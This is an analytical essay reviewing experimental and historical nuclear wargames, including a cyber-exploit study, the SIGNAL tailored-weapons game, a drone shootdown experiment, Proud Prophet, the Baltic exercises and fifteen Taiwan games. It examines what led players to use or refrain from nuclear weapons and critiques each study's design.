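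The exploit affected much more than whether teams used nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, 45 percent of the teams with only an exploit attacked Other State's nuclear command system. About half that share did so among teams that also had a vulnerability, which suggests that some feared a similar attack. By the second scenario this caution had disappeared, and 82 percent of the exploit-only teams and 92 percent of the teams with both used their exploit.

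Forty-three teams included a counterforce campaign in their strategy for the second scenario. Twenty relied on the cyber attack alone, and nineteen combined it with other means, such as air strikes or special forces raids. The other four planned no cyber attack, and none of them had an exploit. Schneider and colleagues report that teams with only an exploit were more likely to choose air or naval strikes on the enemy's nuclear forces, but they don't give the share in each condition.

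They attribute this to overconfidence. The better evidence comes from the teams without an exploit. Just over 30 percent of them wrote a cyber attack on Other State's nuclear command system into their second plan, although their handout had told them that they had no access to it. The teams with an exploit provide weaker evidence because their handout gave the attack a high probability of success, and they may have just believed it. Many players also thought a cyber attack less escalatory than the alternatives because it was covert, but a government that suddenly loses contact with its nuclear forces might not see it that way.

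### The plans that never met

Vulnerable teams did not strike early, but some took other precautions that could be dangerous. They planned to give lower commanders launch authority in advance (predelegation) or to automate launches. One team in the first scenario delegated authority to its commanders and ordered them to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyber attack on the command system. Another wanted every nuclear site to have authority to fire back if Our State lost the war. Schneider and colleagues say that many teams turned to such measures, but they give examples rather than a count.

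The one-sided design probably hides much of this risk. A team that ordered its commanders to answer a cyber attack with nuclear weapons counts as a team that did not use them, yet more than four in five of the teams with an exploit planned the kind of attack that would trigger such an order. Had the teams played each other, two cabinets that both meant to avoid nuclear war could have started one. Something very similar happened in BETA, when Blue unknowingly triggered Red's old contingency order. The 9 percent figure covers only teams that chose nuclear use outright, and leaves out those whose plans would have led to it.

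### What held the other teams back?

Schneider and colleagues read the low rate of use as a sign that the nuclear taboo remains strong. Players' comments give this reading some support. One described firing nuclear weapons as a Rubicon that the team did not want to be first to cross, and another wrote of being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal".

However, Other State could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons, so fear would have led to the same result as a taboo. The differences between the four groups also fit Pauly's deterrence explanation fairly well. In the inequality above, an exploit lowers $p$, the chance that the opponent retaliates, but does not change the moral objection $E$. Nuclear use rose from zero in the groups without an exploit to 21 percent in the group with only an exploit, so at least some teams were holding back because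 of retaliation and not because they thought nuclear use was forbidden.

Of the exploit-only teams, 79 percent did not use nuclear weapons. They may have distrusted the exploit, whose effects could wear off at any time, thought a conventional strike might be enough, or had moral reasons. Asked why they had refrained, players in the second scenario wrote of avoiding nuclear war at all cost or avoiding catastrophic losses and deaths. Either answer could reflect fear or moral objections. Separating the two would require a condition in which Other State had no nuclear weapons, which this game did not include.

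### Does a smaller nuclear weapon lower the threshold?

DETEX did not settle whether players would use a small nuclear weapon if it plainly worked. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used a different method to examine a related question about tailored nuclear weapons, which have a low explosive yield or a special effect, such as an electromagnetic pulse that disables electrical equipment. Supporters argue that these weapons strengthen deterrence because threats to use them are more believable. Critics argue that leaders will be more willing to use them because they kill fewer civilians, and that one small strike could lead to an unlimited nuclear exchange.

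Their game, SIGNAL, is closer to a board game than to a crisis game. Three players, Green, Purple and Orange, each run a country on a map of hexagonal cells. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. Orange, which has none, gets somewhat more resources and a bonus point to compensate. Players score points for building infrastructure, controlling resources and losing as little home territory as possible. The player with the highest score after five rounds wins.

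At the start of each round, players talk, trade and threaten. They place tokens on cells where they might act and lay action cards face down. The back of each card shows its category (infrastructure, conventional force or nuclear weapons) but not the exact action or target. Players can bluff, although laying a card costs money. They then take turns in random order, playing their cards or passing. At the end of the round, the computer calculates income and scores. A high-yield nuclear card permanently destroys six cells, a low-yield card destroys one, and an electromagnetic pulse card disables the infrastructure in one cell for a round.

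Letchford, Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues did not build a penalty for nuclear use into the rules, because it might have biased players against the behaviour they wanted to study. In the game, a nuclear attack costs about as much as a conventional one. Players had to create any norms or deterrent threats themselves, and some negotiated promises not to use nuclear weapons first or offered Orange a nuclear umbrella. Some ignored the game's goals and provoked other players for fun or fired nuclear weapons at random.

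Reddie and Goldblum analysed 425 online games with 1,275 players. They recruited some players through a Berkeley laboratory and others through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where people do small tasks for pay. In 209 games Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons, and in the other 216 they also had tailored ones.

They estimated the effect with a logistic regression, a model for outcomes that either happen or don't:

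$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x$$

Here $p$ is the probability that somebody uses a nuclear weapon during the game, and $x$ is 1 if the game includes tailored weapons and 0 if it doesn't. Reddie and Goldblum report $\beta_0 = 0.981$ and $\beta_1 = 0.021$. Solving for $p$ gives 72.7 percent without tailored weapons (152 of 209 games) and 73.1 percent with them (158 of 216), so the tailored weapons made no visible difference.

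The standard error of $\beta_1$ is 0.218, so the data are compatible with any rate from about 64 to 81 percent in the games with tailored weapons. They rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

Players might have used nuclear weapons mainly in the last round, when no one could retaliate, so Reddie and Goldblum repeated the analysis without that round. Their coefficients then put the rate of nuclear use at 61 percent in games without tailored weapons and 66 percent in games with them, a difference that could still be due to chance. In 269 of the 310 games that went nuclear, players had used nuclear weapons before the final round, so knowing when the game would end explains only a small part of the nuclear use.

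The researchers also tested whether players used tailored weapons in place of larger ones. High-yield use was about 71 percent in games with only high-yield weapons and 69 percent in games that also had tailored ones, which is weak evidence of substitution. Electromagnetic pulse cards made up less than 4 percent of all nuclear use, probably because their damage was temporary and gave players little scoring advantage.

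Reddie and Goldblum rightly analyse first use separately, because players who attacked first may have had different reasons from players who were attacked. About 36 percent of the nuclear-armed players used a nuclear weapon first, whether or not they had tailored weapons. The study's figures for any nuclear use by an individual player are less helpful. The coefficients are identical to those for whole games, and the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits, is exactly twice as large. This would happen if the data assigned each game's outcome to both armed players, in which case the figures could not show how often players struck back.

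### The same question in a survey

Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people, who advised a leader through three events: an adversary's plan for a military base in a neighbouring country, a cyber attack of unknown origin, and a nuclear threat. Among respondents whose only nuclear options were high-yield weapons, 33 percent recommended nuclear use at some point. Among those who also had tailored nuclear weapons, 64 percent did, but only 20 percent recommended high-yield weapons.

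| | High-yield weapons only | High-yield and tailored weapons |
|---|---|---|
| SIGNAL games with any nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
| Survey respondents recommending any nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Survey respondents ranking nuclear use first | 9% | 15% |

Tailored weapons thus roughly doubled the share of survey respondents who recommended nuclear use but had no measurable effect in the games. In the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019), Reddie had written that players with a goal are arguably more likely than survey respondents to show how they would really respond, because survey respondents have nothing to win or lose by their answers.

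The survey's design may also have produced part of its effect. Respondents could choose as many options as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had three nuclear options on the list while the others had one. A person who ticks several boxes without much thought is more likely to tick a nuclear one when there are more of them. The effect shrank as Reddie and Goldblum looked at stronger commitments. When they counted only respondents who ranked nuclear use first, the shares were 9 and 15 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

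But SIGNAL has its own weakness as a test of the critics' argument. Critics expect a smaller weapon to be easier to use because it kills fewer people, which weakens the moral objection and reduces the damage to a leader's reputation. A SIGNAL player who destroys six cells loses some goodwill and perhaps invites an attack, but has no victims to imagine and no allied public to answer to. If $E$ and $R$ are already close to zero without tailored weapons, these weapons cannot reduce them much further. The finding that they made no difference in SIGNAL is therefore weak evidence about how a real government would behave.

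The 73 percent is also not comparable with the 33 percent, because a SIGNAL game counts as nuclear if either of two armed players fires a nuclear card in any of five rounds, while each survey answer comes from one person. The share of armed players who fired first, 36 percent, is much closer to the survey figure. Comparing SIGNAL with the 9 percent in the game that Schneider and colleagues ran is just as risky. Random assignment lets researchers measure the effect of changing one feature while holding the others constant, but the rate of nuclear use itself also depends on the features held constant, including the scoring, the cost of a strike, and whether one person or a cabinet decides.

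### Drones and crewed aircraft

Players in the nuclear experiments took many steps below the nuclear threshold, and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, examined what makes players hold back at that level. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five. Each team played a US military planning cell and had thirty minutes to advise a senior commander. In the scenario, Katunia, a fictional state in a territorial dispute with a US ally, has shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the ally's territory. Three teams read that the aircraft was an MC-12 and its crew of four had died. The other four read the same account, except that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone.

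All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, while none of the four that had lost a drone did. The teams that had lost a drone suggested public condemnation, a complaint at the United Nations, sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights, or a show of force near the border. Seven teams is a tiny sample, but if the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams recommended strikes, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that they were the three that had lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg also ran a survey experiment with military officers, which he says supports the result.

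He then searched the teams' discussions for their reasons, much as Pauly had searched the Cold War files for kinds of talk. All three teams that had lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's ability to attack again, and two also wanted to punish it. No drone team expressed either aim. Other concerns appeared in both groups. Six of the seven teams worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation, so at least two recommended strikes despite this worry. Five teams were concerned about looking weak, and at least two of those recommended no strikes.

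Lin-Greenberg's teams show that officers can sincerely voice concern about retaliation or escalation and escalate anyway. Players in the Cold War games often voiced the same concern, but the transcripts alone therefore can't establish that it held them back. Researchers can learn whether a reason matters by comparing teams that face different situations. Pauly had no such comparison because nobody had deliberately varied the Cold War scenarios.

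Lin-Greenberg's result can be compared with real events. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump pointed out that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyber attack. The officers in Lin-Greenberg's games behaved much as these governments did, but the cases don't independently confirm the experiment, because he knew of them when he developed his theory. Researchers have no comparable pair of crises for first use of nuclear weapons.

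### What experiments gain and what they give up

Experiments avoid a weakness in Pauly's count, which included crises that gave players no reason to consider a nuclear strike. In Schneider and colleagues' second scenario, every team faced an invasion and a nuclear threat, so every team that refrained had at least some reason to consider nuclear use. The individual surveys also recorded the opinions of players whose teams had outvoted them. One player had wanted to disable Other State's forces with the exploit and then overwhelm it with nuclear weapons. A Cold War file would probably have recorded the team's decision and left out this player's opinion, as happened with the views of Walt Rostow's teammates.

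Experimenters pay for these gains with shorter games, fewer moves and, usually, less senior players. SIGMA I-64 is a useful comparison.

| Game | Who played | Time | Moves | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA I-64 | Officials and officers | 4 days | 2 | Human teams |
| Schneider and colleagues | Officials, officers, academics, business people and students | About 3 hours | 1 in each scenario | None |
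| SIGNAL online, used by Reddie and Goldblum | Laboratory recruits and online workers, among others | About 1 hour | 5 rounds | Two other players |
| Lin-Greenberg | People with military experience | 30 minutes | 1 | None |

In the cyber game, 56 percent of players had at least fifteen years of professional experience, and 16 percent claimed nuclear expertise. Sessions took place at the Naval War College and at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and one online player had been a head of state. Unlike the SIGMA games, however, the cyber game generally did not bring together the people who would advise a president in a crisis. Letchford and colleagues accept that SIGNAL lacks the immersion of older games and their contact with professional policymakers, and they recommend using it alongside those games.

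Single-move games have another limitation, which is that players never face the consequences of their choices. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider define a wargame as having outcomes that follow from the players' choices, but in Lin-Greenberg's own game and in Schneider's, the session ends when the team hands in its plan. These games lie somewhere between a wargame and a survey. They are still more absorbing than a survey, because players argue for up to three hours and have to agree on a plan. When Schneider and colleagues used the same scenario in an online version of the game and in a survey, 97.5 percent of the players answered comprehension questions correctly, compared with 73 percent of the survey respondents.

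The researchers deliberately left out an opponent and an umpire so that every team would face exactly the same situation and no umpire's ruling could distort the comparison. Lin-Greenberg concedes that this makes the interaction between the two sides less realistic. Schneider and colleagues had worried that players would treat a single move as the whole crisis. They were partly reassured because many plans contained instructions such as "if Other State does this, we will do that", and because some teams said they were saving their exploit for later.

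But a team's plan for a later move may differ from what it would do when that move came. In BETA, Blue used nuclear weapons after its conventional attack had stalled on the road to Berlin. In the cyber game, most teams ordered air and naval attacks but never learned whether these had worked, so no team had to decide what to do after losing a conventional battle. If players are more willing to use nuclear weapons when their other weapons have failed, 9 percent is too low an estimate for a long war.

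SIGNAL lets players respond to one another over several rounds, but its world is deliberately unlike ours. In early tests, Letchford and colleagues found that even a superficial resemblance to a real country changed how people played, so they redrew the map and avoided colours such as red. Even in an abstract game, though, players may think of real countries. In the survey after the cyber game, 59 percent of players said they had thought of a particular country, with answers ranging from India and Pakistan to Russia, North Korea and Venezuela. Schneider and colleagues found no consistent pattern in these answers, so they probably did not distort the comparison between conditions, but teams with identical handouts were not all imagining the same war.

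A researcher could in principle get both depth and a large sample by running a long game with senior officials many times. Lin-Greenberg ran only seven half-hour games and explains that national security professionals have too little time for more. Schneider and Ganz estimate almost a thousand hours for a SIGMA game. At that rate, one game for each of the 115 teams in the cyber experiment would take around 115,000 hours, or more than fifty years of full-time work for one person, and senior officials would still have to be recruited.

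## In which games did players use nuclear weapons?

Unlike the teams in the cyber game, players in several other games saw a conventional campaign go wrong, and some of them used nuclear weapons. This happened in BETA, the Berlin game in Pauly's set. Other cases come from a very large Pentagon game in 1983, White House exercises in 2016, and a 2024 study of a war over Taiwan. These cases are useful for learning what was happening when players used nuclear weapons, but they can't be used to estimate how often players do so, because people write more about games that went nuclear than about games that did not.

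### Proud Prophet, 1983

Proud Prophet, a twelve-day game about a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, began in June 1983 and involved several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA, the State Department and other agencies. According to *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the U.S. Army War College's War Room, the idea came from Thomas Schelling, who had wanted to run a superpower crisis exercise under Kennedy, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara opposed it. Schelling directed Control in the 1983 game. The organisers wanted to test existing war plans under the stress of a crisis, so Blue followed NATO doctrine and Red followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them.

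Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defense secretary, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final decisions. They took part in secret because Weinberger thought players would behave differently if they knew he and Vessey were involved, and that a leak could reveal the game to the Soviet Union at a tense time. Phillip Karber, a defense analyst who had helped create the game, stood in for Weinberger, and a retired Air Force general stood in for Vessey.

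In the game, the Soviet Union attacks Bonn, the West German capital, with a biological agent, and NATO takes four days to work out who did it. Warsaw Pact forces then invade. NATO holds at first, but the Soviets use chemical weapons on its air bases and start to break through. Weinberger orders the use of a limited number of low-yield nuclear artillery shells, which makes Blue the first to use nuclear weapons.

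The Soviets reply in kind, and the front stabilises. Both sides still escalate to longer-range nuclear weapons, which wreck ports and bridges across Western and Central Europe, and then to strategic strikes on military targets that also damage cities. They explain their actions to each other over a hotline, but neither trusts the other. Finally Weinberger orders the last stage of NATO's doctrine, a massive strike on Soviet nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, urban and industrial targets. The simulated deaths total half a billion.

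Little of this account comes from the official record. The Defense Department has declassified the after-action report but blacked out much of it, including the findings. War Room relies mainly on a 2022 interview with Karber, an article by the journalist William Langewiesche, and a book by Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game. Karber had inside knowledge of the game, but he was recalling events from almost forty years earlier. The account also describes strikes on a naval base at Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad, both in Soviet territory, but later calls the European Soviet Union untouched.

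Other retellings differ in tone and sometimes in substance. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *nuclear war games* (2024), a blog post, quotes a press account in which the players had grown angry by the time Paris, London and every major German and Polish city had been destroyed. Another post, *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end*, quotes a version in which Schelling put forward many scenarios, including some where the United States attacked first, and all of them ended in full nuclear war. That is hard to reconcile with Karber's version, which describes a single continuous war. All the accounts agree that the game produced a large nuclear exchange. The claim that Blue fired first, to stop a breakthrough, relies on Karber and Langewiesche.

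If they are right, Proud Prophet is probably the most important counterexample to the restraint Pauly documents, because Weinberger was the serving defense secretary. But he was trying out plans that already called for nuclear weapons when conventional defense failed. Bracken reports that Weinberger and Vessey afterwards rejected several of these ideas, including early nuclear use and launch on warning, which means firing missiles as soon as sensors report an attack. The order to fire is therefore better evidence of what the plans required than of what the two men would have chosen after thinking it through.

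War Room also concludes that the American participants misunderstood Soviet doctrine, because they expected limited nuclear strikes to bring a ceasefire and the Soviet side instead retaliated massively. But Americans played the Soviet side too, so the game could show only that two groups of American officials disagreed about how the Soviet Union would respond, not which group was right.

### Two replies to the same Russian strike

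Accounts of the Baltic games go back to *The Bomb*, a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan. Several news outlets have repeated the story without independently confirming it. The Insider, a news site, dates the games to 2016, under President Obama. In the scenario, Russia invades a Baltic state and NATO defeats the invasion on the ground. Russia then fires a low-yield nuclear weapon at NATO troops or at a base in Germany.

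Officials from the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, one level below the cabinet, played one version. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Latest US Nuclear War Game Gets Real*, the military officials wanted to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A civilian official suggested a conventional response, since NATO already had the advantage, and the group chose that option.

The principals, who head the departments, faced the same strike and made the opposite decision. According to a Slate article quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, they believed they had to use nuclear weapons to keep their credibility with allies and adversaries. They fired a few at Belarus, which had played no part in the Russian attack. Presumably they wanted to respond in kind without hitting Russia itself.

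Concern for reputation held players back in the Cold War games, but it gave these principals a reason to strike, because they worried about being known as the country that did not answer a nuclear attack. In the inequality for Pauly's five explanations, reputation ($R$) appears only as a reason not to strike, but it can become a reason to strike after an enemy has struck first.

These two games are not enough to conclude that higher-ranking officials are more willing to use nuclear weapons. Each group played once, the deputies were divided, and one persuasive person may have decided the outcome in either room.

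In February 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper took part in a short exercise at Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. According to The Cipher Brief, Russia again fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at a NATO site during a conventional war, and an official standing in for the president authorised a limited nuclear strike on a Russian target. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a congressman also attended to learn about the process, so the session may have been as much a demonstration as a test. In both this exercise and the Baltic games, the Russian strike was part of the scenario, and the Americans decided only how to respond.

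### Fifteen games about Taiwan

The best-documented games took place in 2024. *Confronting Armageddon* (Mark Cancian, 2024) describes how a team from MIT and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the same simulated war fifteen times. The Defense Department funded the research, according to *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, by team members Matthew Cancian and Heginbotham.

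Each game began with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. The 85 players came from government, the military, universities and think tanks, and all but one played only once. About a third were generals or admirals, former senior officials, or senior scholars with government experience. According to the MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games*, two of the fifteen games took place at Endicott House, the country house where Schelling had run games for MIT, and 20 experts took part in them.

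The players formed American, Chinese and Japanese teams, and the American team also controlled Taiwan's forces. Each turn covered three and a half days of war. The control team used probability tables to work out the results of missile attacks, submarine hunts and other engagements. After every turn, the teams could send each other notes offering a ceasefire. Between games, the researchers varied China's nuclear posture and whether the American commander had authority to strike the Chinese mainland.

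The players took the roles of theatre commanders, so they could only recommend a nuclear strike to their national leaders, played by Control. To see as many cases of escalation as possible, Control approved every request, but the players did not know it would. They were told to achieve their objectives "preferably without the use of nuclear weapons" and to leave political and moral considerations to the national leaders. They were also told that failure would have national and personal consequences.

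That last instruction matters for a study of restraint because a commander who follows it can leave precedent, reputation and ethics ($P$, $R$ and $E$ in the inequality) to someone else and consider only what a strike would achieve and how the enemy would respond. In most governments a superior could still refuse the request, but here nobody did.

#### How often, and by whom

China teams used nuclear weapons in seven of the fifteen games when they were facing defeat on Taiwan, and an American team used them first in an eighth. This count excludes electromagnetic pulse attacks. In two games, the China team opened the war with a pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. One American team replied with a pulse of its own and the other did not respond, and both games then continued conventionally. Some form of nuclear use occurred in eight to ten games, depending on whether those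 two overlap with the eight.

The seven Chinese decisions had very different consequences, depending on how the American team replied.

| American response to Chinese nuclear use | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew from the war | 2 | Ceasefire with a Chinese enclave on Taiwan |
| Attacked China's nuclear forces | 1 | Ceasefire with a Chinese enclave on Taiwan |
| Attacked cities, or military and economic targets in them | 3 | Strategic nuclear exchange |
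| Attacked Chinese forces on Taiwan | 1 | Return to the situation before the war |

Some American teams first tried to ignore the Chinese nuclear strikes and keep fighting conventionally. The China teams then used more nuclear weapons, and the Americans had to choose between retaliating and withdrawing. Matthew Cancian (2025) reports in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* that a limited American reply worked in only one game, where the team needed eight warheads to neutralise the Chinese ground forces on Taiwan. He warns that even this outcome was worse than a settlement before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

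#### Why the China teams fired

China usually landed troops and established a beachhead, but between the third and fifth weeks it lost much of the amphibious fleet that supplied them. Without a working port or airfield on the island, the troops faced defeat. Many China teams thought a decisive defeat might bring down the Communist Party, so they took the risk of using nuclear weapons because they would lose almost everything anyway if they lost the war. The researchers call this "gambling for resurrection." These teams typically used between 12 and 30 weapons.

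The American team that used nuclear weapons first also feared losing, although it was mistaken. By the end of the first week, the United States and Japan had typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships, including two aircraft carriers. These losses shocked two American teams into believing they were heading for defeat. The umpires thought these wars were going normally and expected the Americans to recover. One team accepted a bad settlement, and the other used nuclear weapons.

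Matthew Cancian writes that in two games an American team launched a large strike on China's nuclear forces to limit the damage China could do. One of these games is in the table above, and the other must be the game in which the Americans fired first. Both strikes went badly for the Americans. China kept enough mobile missiles to destroy several American cities and ended up with a favourable outcome.

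Fear of retaliation, the most common reason for restraint in Pauly's count, did not stop the China teams that used nuclear weapons. They knew the United States had more warheads and could devastate their country, but they thought a strategic attack was unlikely as long as the Americans could not disarm China. The same fear influenced their choice of targets. Most China teams saw a nuclear attack on Japan, an American ally, as equivalent to one on the United States. China teams used nuclear weapons against Japan in only one case, compared with five against the United States.

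The researchers had expected that several other factors might lead teams to use nuclear weapons. Neither American attacks on the mainland nor conventional attacks that hit Chinese nuclear forces provoked a nuclear response. Running low on conventional munitions did not lead teams to use nuclear weapons either. Low-yield weapons mattered only slightly, which fits Reddie and Goldblum's finding that tailored weapons made no visible difference in SIGNAL.

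These negative findings are less certain than the main one. The researchers varied two features over fifteen games, so they had only a few games for each combination and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Mark Cancian recommends that American war plans accept more risk in striking the mainland, partly because no China team responded with nuclear weapons. Fifteen games seem too few to support that advice, especially since real Chinese leaders might value their territory differently from Americans playing them.

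#### What the study can and can't show

Looming defeat did not always lead to nuclear use. China teams reached a crisis in twelve games but did not ask for nuclear weapons in five of them. Most of those five probably accepted a phased withdrawal, in which China takes its troops home and gets back any prisoners. Five games ended this way, none of them among the seven in which a China team had used nuclear weapons in a crisis. The terms amounted to a Chinese defeat but let the government claim that it had only meant to punish Taiwan. The researchers conclude that diplomacy did more to prevent nuclear use than nuclear threats did. Their evidence is plausible, but the teams that wanted to avoid nuclear war may also have been the most willing to accept such terms.

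Both Cancians say the frequency of nuclear use in the games is not an estimate of its probability in a real war. Matthew Cancian suggests that political leaders might hold back because of moral condemnation and the risk of escalation, or might use nuclear weapons in other ways. He also reports that the extent of the escalation surprised players and researchers. Some players raised the reputational damage of breaking the nuclear taboo even though their role did not require it.

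The frequency of nuclear use also depends on the rules because the tables for conventional combat tended to produce early Chinese success followed by setbacks, which repeatedly put China teams in the position where nuclear use was most tempting. Different tables would have changed how many teams faced that choice. The more useful figure is therefore that seven of the twelve China teams whose invasions were failing used nuclear weapons. Even this figure reflects how American experts, some of them from the intelligence community, expect a Chinese commander to behave.

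The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, ran two smaller Taiwan exercises in the summer of 2022. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report*, the Red teams felt confident that China's growing arsenal could survive an attack, which left them free to threaten or carry out limited nuclear strikes. CNAS's *Avoiding the Brink* (2023) describes its insights as tentative. Like the reasoning of the China teams in the larger study, the result suggests that players may be more willing to use a few nuclear weapons when they trust their own side's ability to retaliate.

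### When the planners choose the strike

Two games reported in 2026 included nuclear use, but their designers wrote some or all of it into the scenario. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes an exercise by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The designers introduced nuclear escalation between the United States and China three weeks into a 2030 war over Taiwan, and gave China an advantage in non-strategic (tactical) nuclear weapons.

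The Heritage Foundation concluded that such a war would create strong pressure for nuclear use, particularly on the American-led coalition, that escalation could stay below a large strategic exchange, and that the United States would be short of non-strategic nuclear weapons. Results from the CSIS and MIT games point the other way on all three conclusions. China teams made seven of the eight first uses in the main count, three of the fifteen games ended in a strategic exchange, and no American team thought it lacked the tactical weapons to reply. Heritage had called for more such weapons before it ran the exercise. Its single exercise, which had escalation built in, is a weak basis for a general claim about which side would be under more pressure to use nuclear weapons first.

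The other game comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (Center for Global Security Research, 2026) describes a scenario in which Russia moves into a Baltic state and later makes limited use of nuclear weapons to avoid losing the war. In a parallel crisis, North Korea secretly uses biological weapons and sets off a nuclear explosion as a demonstration. The scenario shows what its American designers consider a plausible route to nuclear war, but it isn't evidence that players would take that route.

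The same applies, more strongly, to the scripted exercises of the Cold War. NATO held Able Archer 83 in November 1983 to practise releasing nuclear weapons in wartime. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, the exercise ended when there was almost nothing left to destroy. Mark Cancian notes that Soviet war plans assumed nuclear retaliation after NATO's first use, so Warsaw Pact exercises are no better as evidence if they rehearsed those plans.

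Restraint can also come from an exercise's planners. Air University's *Exercising Armageddon*, from an Air Force missile unit, observes that Control steers many current exercises away from a nuclear exchange and that others effectively end once one begins.

### What the cases have in common

Leaving aside exercises, these are the main games in which someone crossed the nuclear threshold.

| Game | First to use nuclear weapons | Situation at the time | Who chose |
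|---|---|---|---|
| BETA, 1960s | Blue, as NATO | Its advance towards Berlin had stalled | Officials playing NATO |
| Proud Prophet, 1983 | Blue, as NATO | Warsaw Pact forces were breaking through | The defense secretary |
| Baltic games, 2016 | Russia | Its invasion had failed | The scenario's designers |
| Taiwan, seven games | China | Its invasion was failing | Experts as theatre commanders |
| Taiwan, one game | United States | The team wrongly believed it was losing | Experts as theatre commanders |

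In every row, the side that fired first was losing a conventional war or thought it was. The designers of the Baltic scenario could have given Russia any motive, and they chose this one. But losing was clearly not enough to make a side use nuclear weapons. In the Vietnam games, Blue was failing and still saw no use for them, and five China teams accepted defeat without asking for them.

One likely difference is whether nuclear weapons seem able to reverse the defeat. A stalled advance, an armoured breakthrough and a fight over a beachhead all offer concentrated military targets, but the guerrillas in South Vietnam did not. In the inequality, an approaching defeat raises $M$, the gain from a strike over the best alternative, by making every other option worse, but only if the strike would accomplish something. The stakes probably also matter. The China teams thought their government might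 fall, while nobody in the SIGMA games seems to have feared that the US government would.

Players were also more willing to use nuclear weapons after the enemy had used them. Five of the seven American teams that faced Chinese nuclear strikes replied with nuclear weapons, as did the principals in the Baltic game and the stand-in president in Esper's exercise. In these cases the enemy has already set the precedent, the moral objection may seem weaker, and restraint can look like surrender. But the deputies in the Baltic game held back when their side was winning, and two American teams withdrew from the war over Taiwan. In Proud Prophet, the Soviets used biological and chemical weapons before NATO fired nuclear weapons. This may have had a similar effect, though the breakthrough at the front was the more immediate reason.

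A military role may also make nuclear use more likely, since a commander can leave the political and moral questions to a superior. The Taiwan games are consistent with this, and among the deputies in the Baltic game, the military officials were the ones who favoured a nuclear reply. But Weinberger and the Baltic principals, who were civilians at the top of the government, also used nuclear weapons. None of these games changed the players' role while keeping the scenario the same, so the effect of the role remains unknown.

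Finally, many of the players who fired expected the other side to limit its response. Blue in BETA kept to tactical weapons at first, NATO's leaders in Proud Prophet assumed that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire, and the China teams judged an attack on their cities unlikely. BETA, Proud Prophet and three of the seven Chinese cases ended in strategic nuclear war.

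## How far do the rules of a game decide whether players escalate?

Most of the players who used nuclear weapons thought they were losing. But a game's rules help determine who is losing, what a side loses by launching a nuclear strike and what else a losing side can try, so the same people might have chosen differently under other rules. The RAND Corporation came close to testing this in the mid-1950s, when two of its divisions built rival games about the Cold War. Players in the mathematicians' game used hydrogen bombs, while players in the social scientists' game never used a nuclear weapon. The political scientist John Emery compares the two games in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* and attributes the difference to how realistic they were.

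### The mathematicians' game

The mathematicians hoped to build a game that could test real Cold War strategies. A test has to be repeatable, so they wrote fixed rules and represented the world in numbers. The players jointly ran nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities. They could trade, negotiate alliances, sabotage rivals through underground groups, acquire foreign bases, and fight with conventional or atomic weapons. A game lasted two weeks, and players could see each other's boards.

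Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted expert judgment built into the model rather than used during play. He compared the player to an analogue computer that takes in a situation and produces a decision.

A rule sheet from 1955 listed what a country lost in a hydrogen-bomb attack.

| Level of attack | When it applied | Capital lost | Population lost | Armed forces lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody had hit the attacker that year or the target the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
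| 2 | Otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | All cases | 60% | 40% | 30% |

If several attacks hit a country in one year, only the worst counted. Emery does not explain what a player needed for a level 3 attack. He sees the table as a sign that the designers had made the horrors of nuclear war certain and countable.

The table also seems to give an advantage to the side that strikes first, which he doesn't discuss. Suppose Blue attacks at level 1. Red loses half its capital and 30 percent of its population. If Red retaliates in the same year, it does so as a country that has already been hit, and unless it can manage a level 3 attack, Blue loses 30 percent of its capital and 15 percent of its population. If Blue had waited for Red to attack, the losses would have been reversed. Both sides end up poorer than if neither had attacked, but the first to strike ends up ahead of the other, which is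 close to the advantage that von Neumann's argument relied on. A third country that stays out of the exchange ends up ahead of both.

One early round ended this way. The American and Soviet players began with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who ran a "synthetic Middle East", then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two years of game time and ended when atomic war broke out. Emery writes that the game went nuclear several times, but he describes only these two endings. The minutes that mention the hydrogen-bomb opening date from May 1954, before the rule sheet, so those players may have used different figures. RAND recorded the two-week game but no longer had a machine that could play the recordings, and Emery says he is not certain why the players were so quick to use the bomb.

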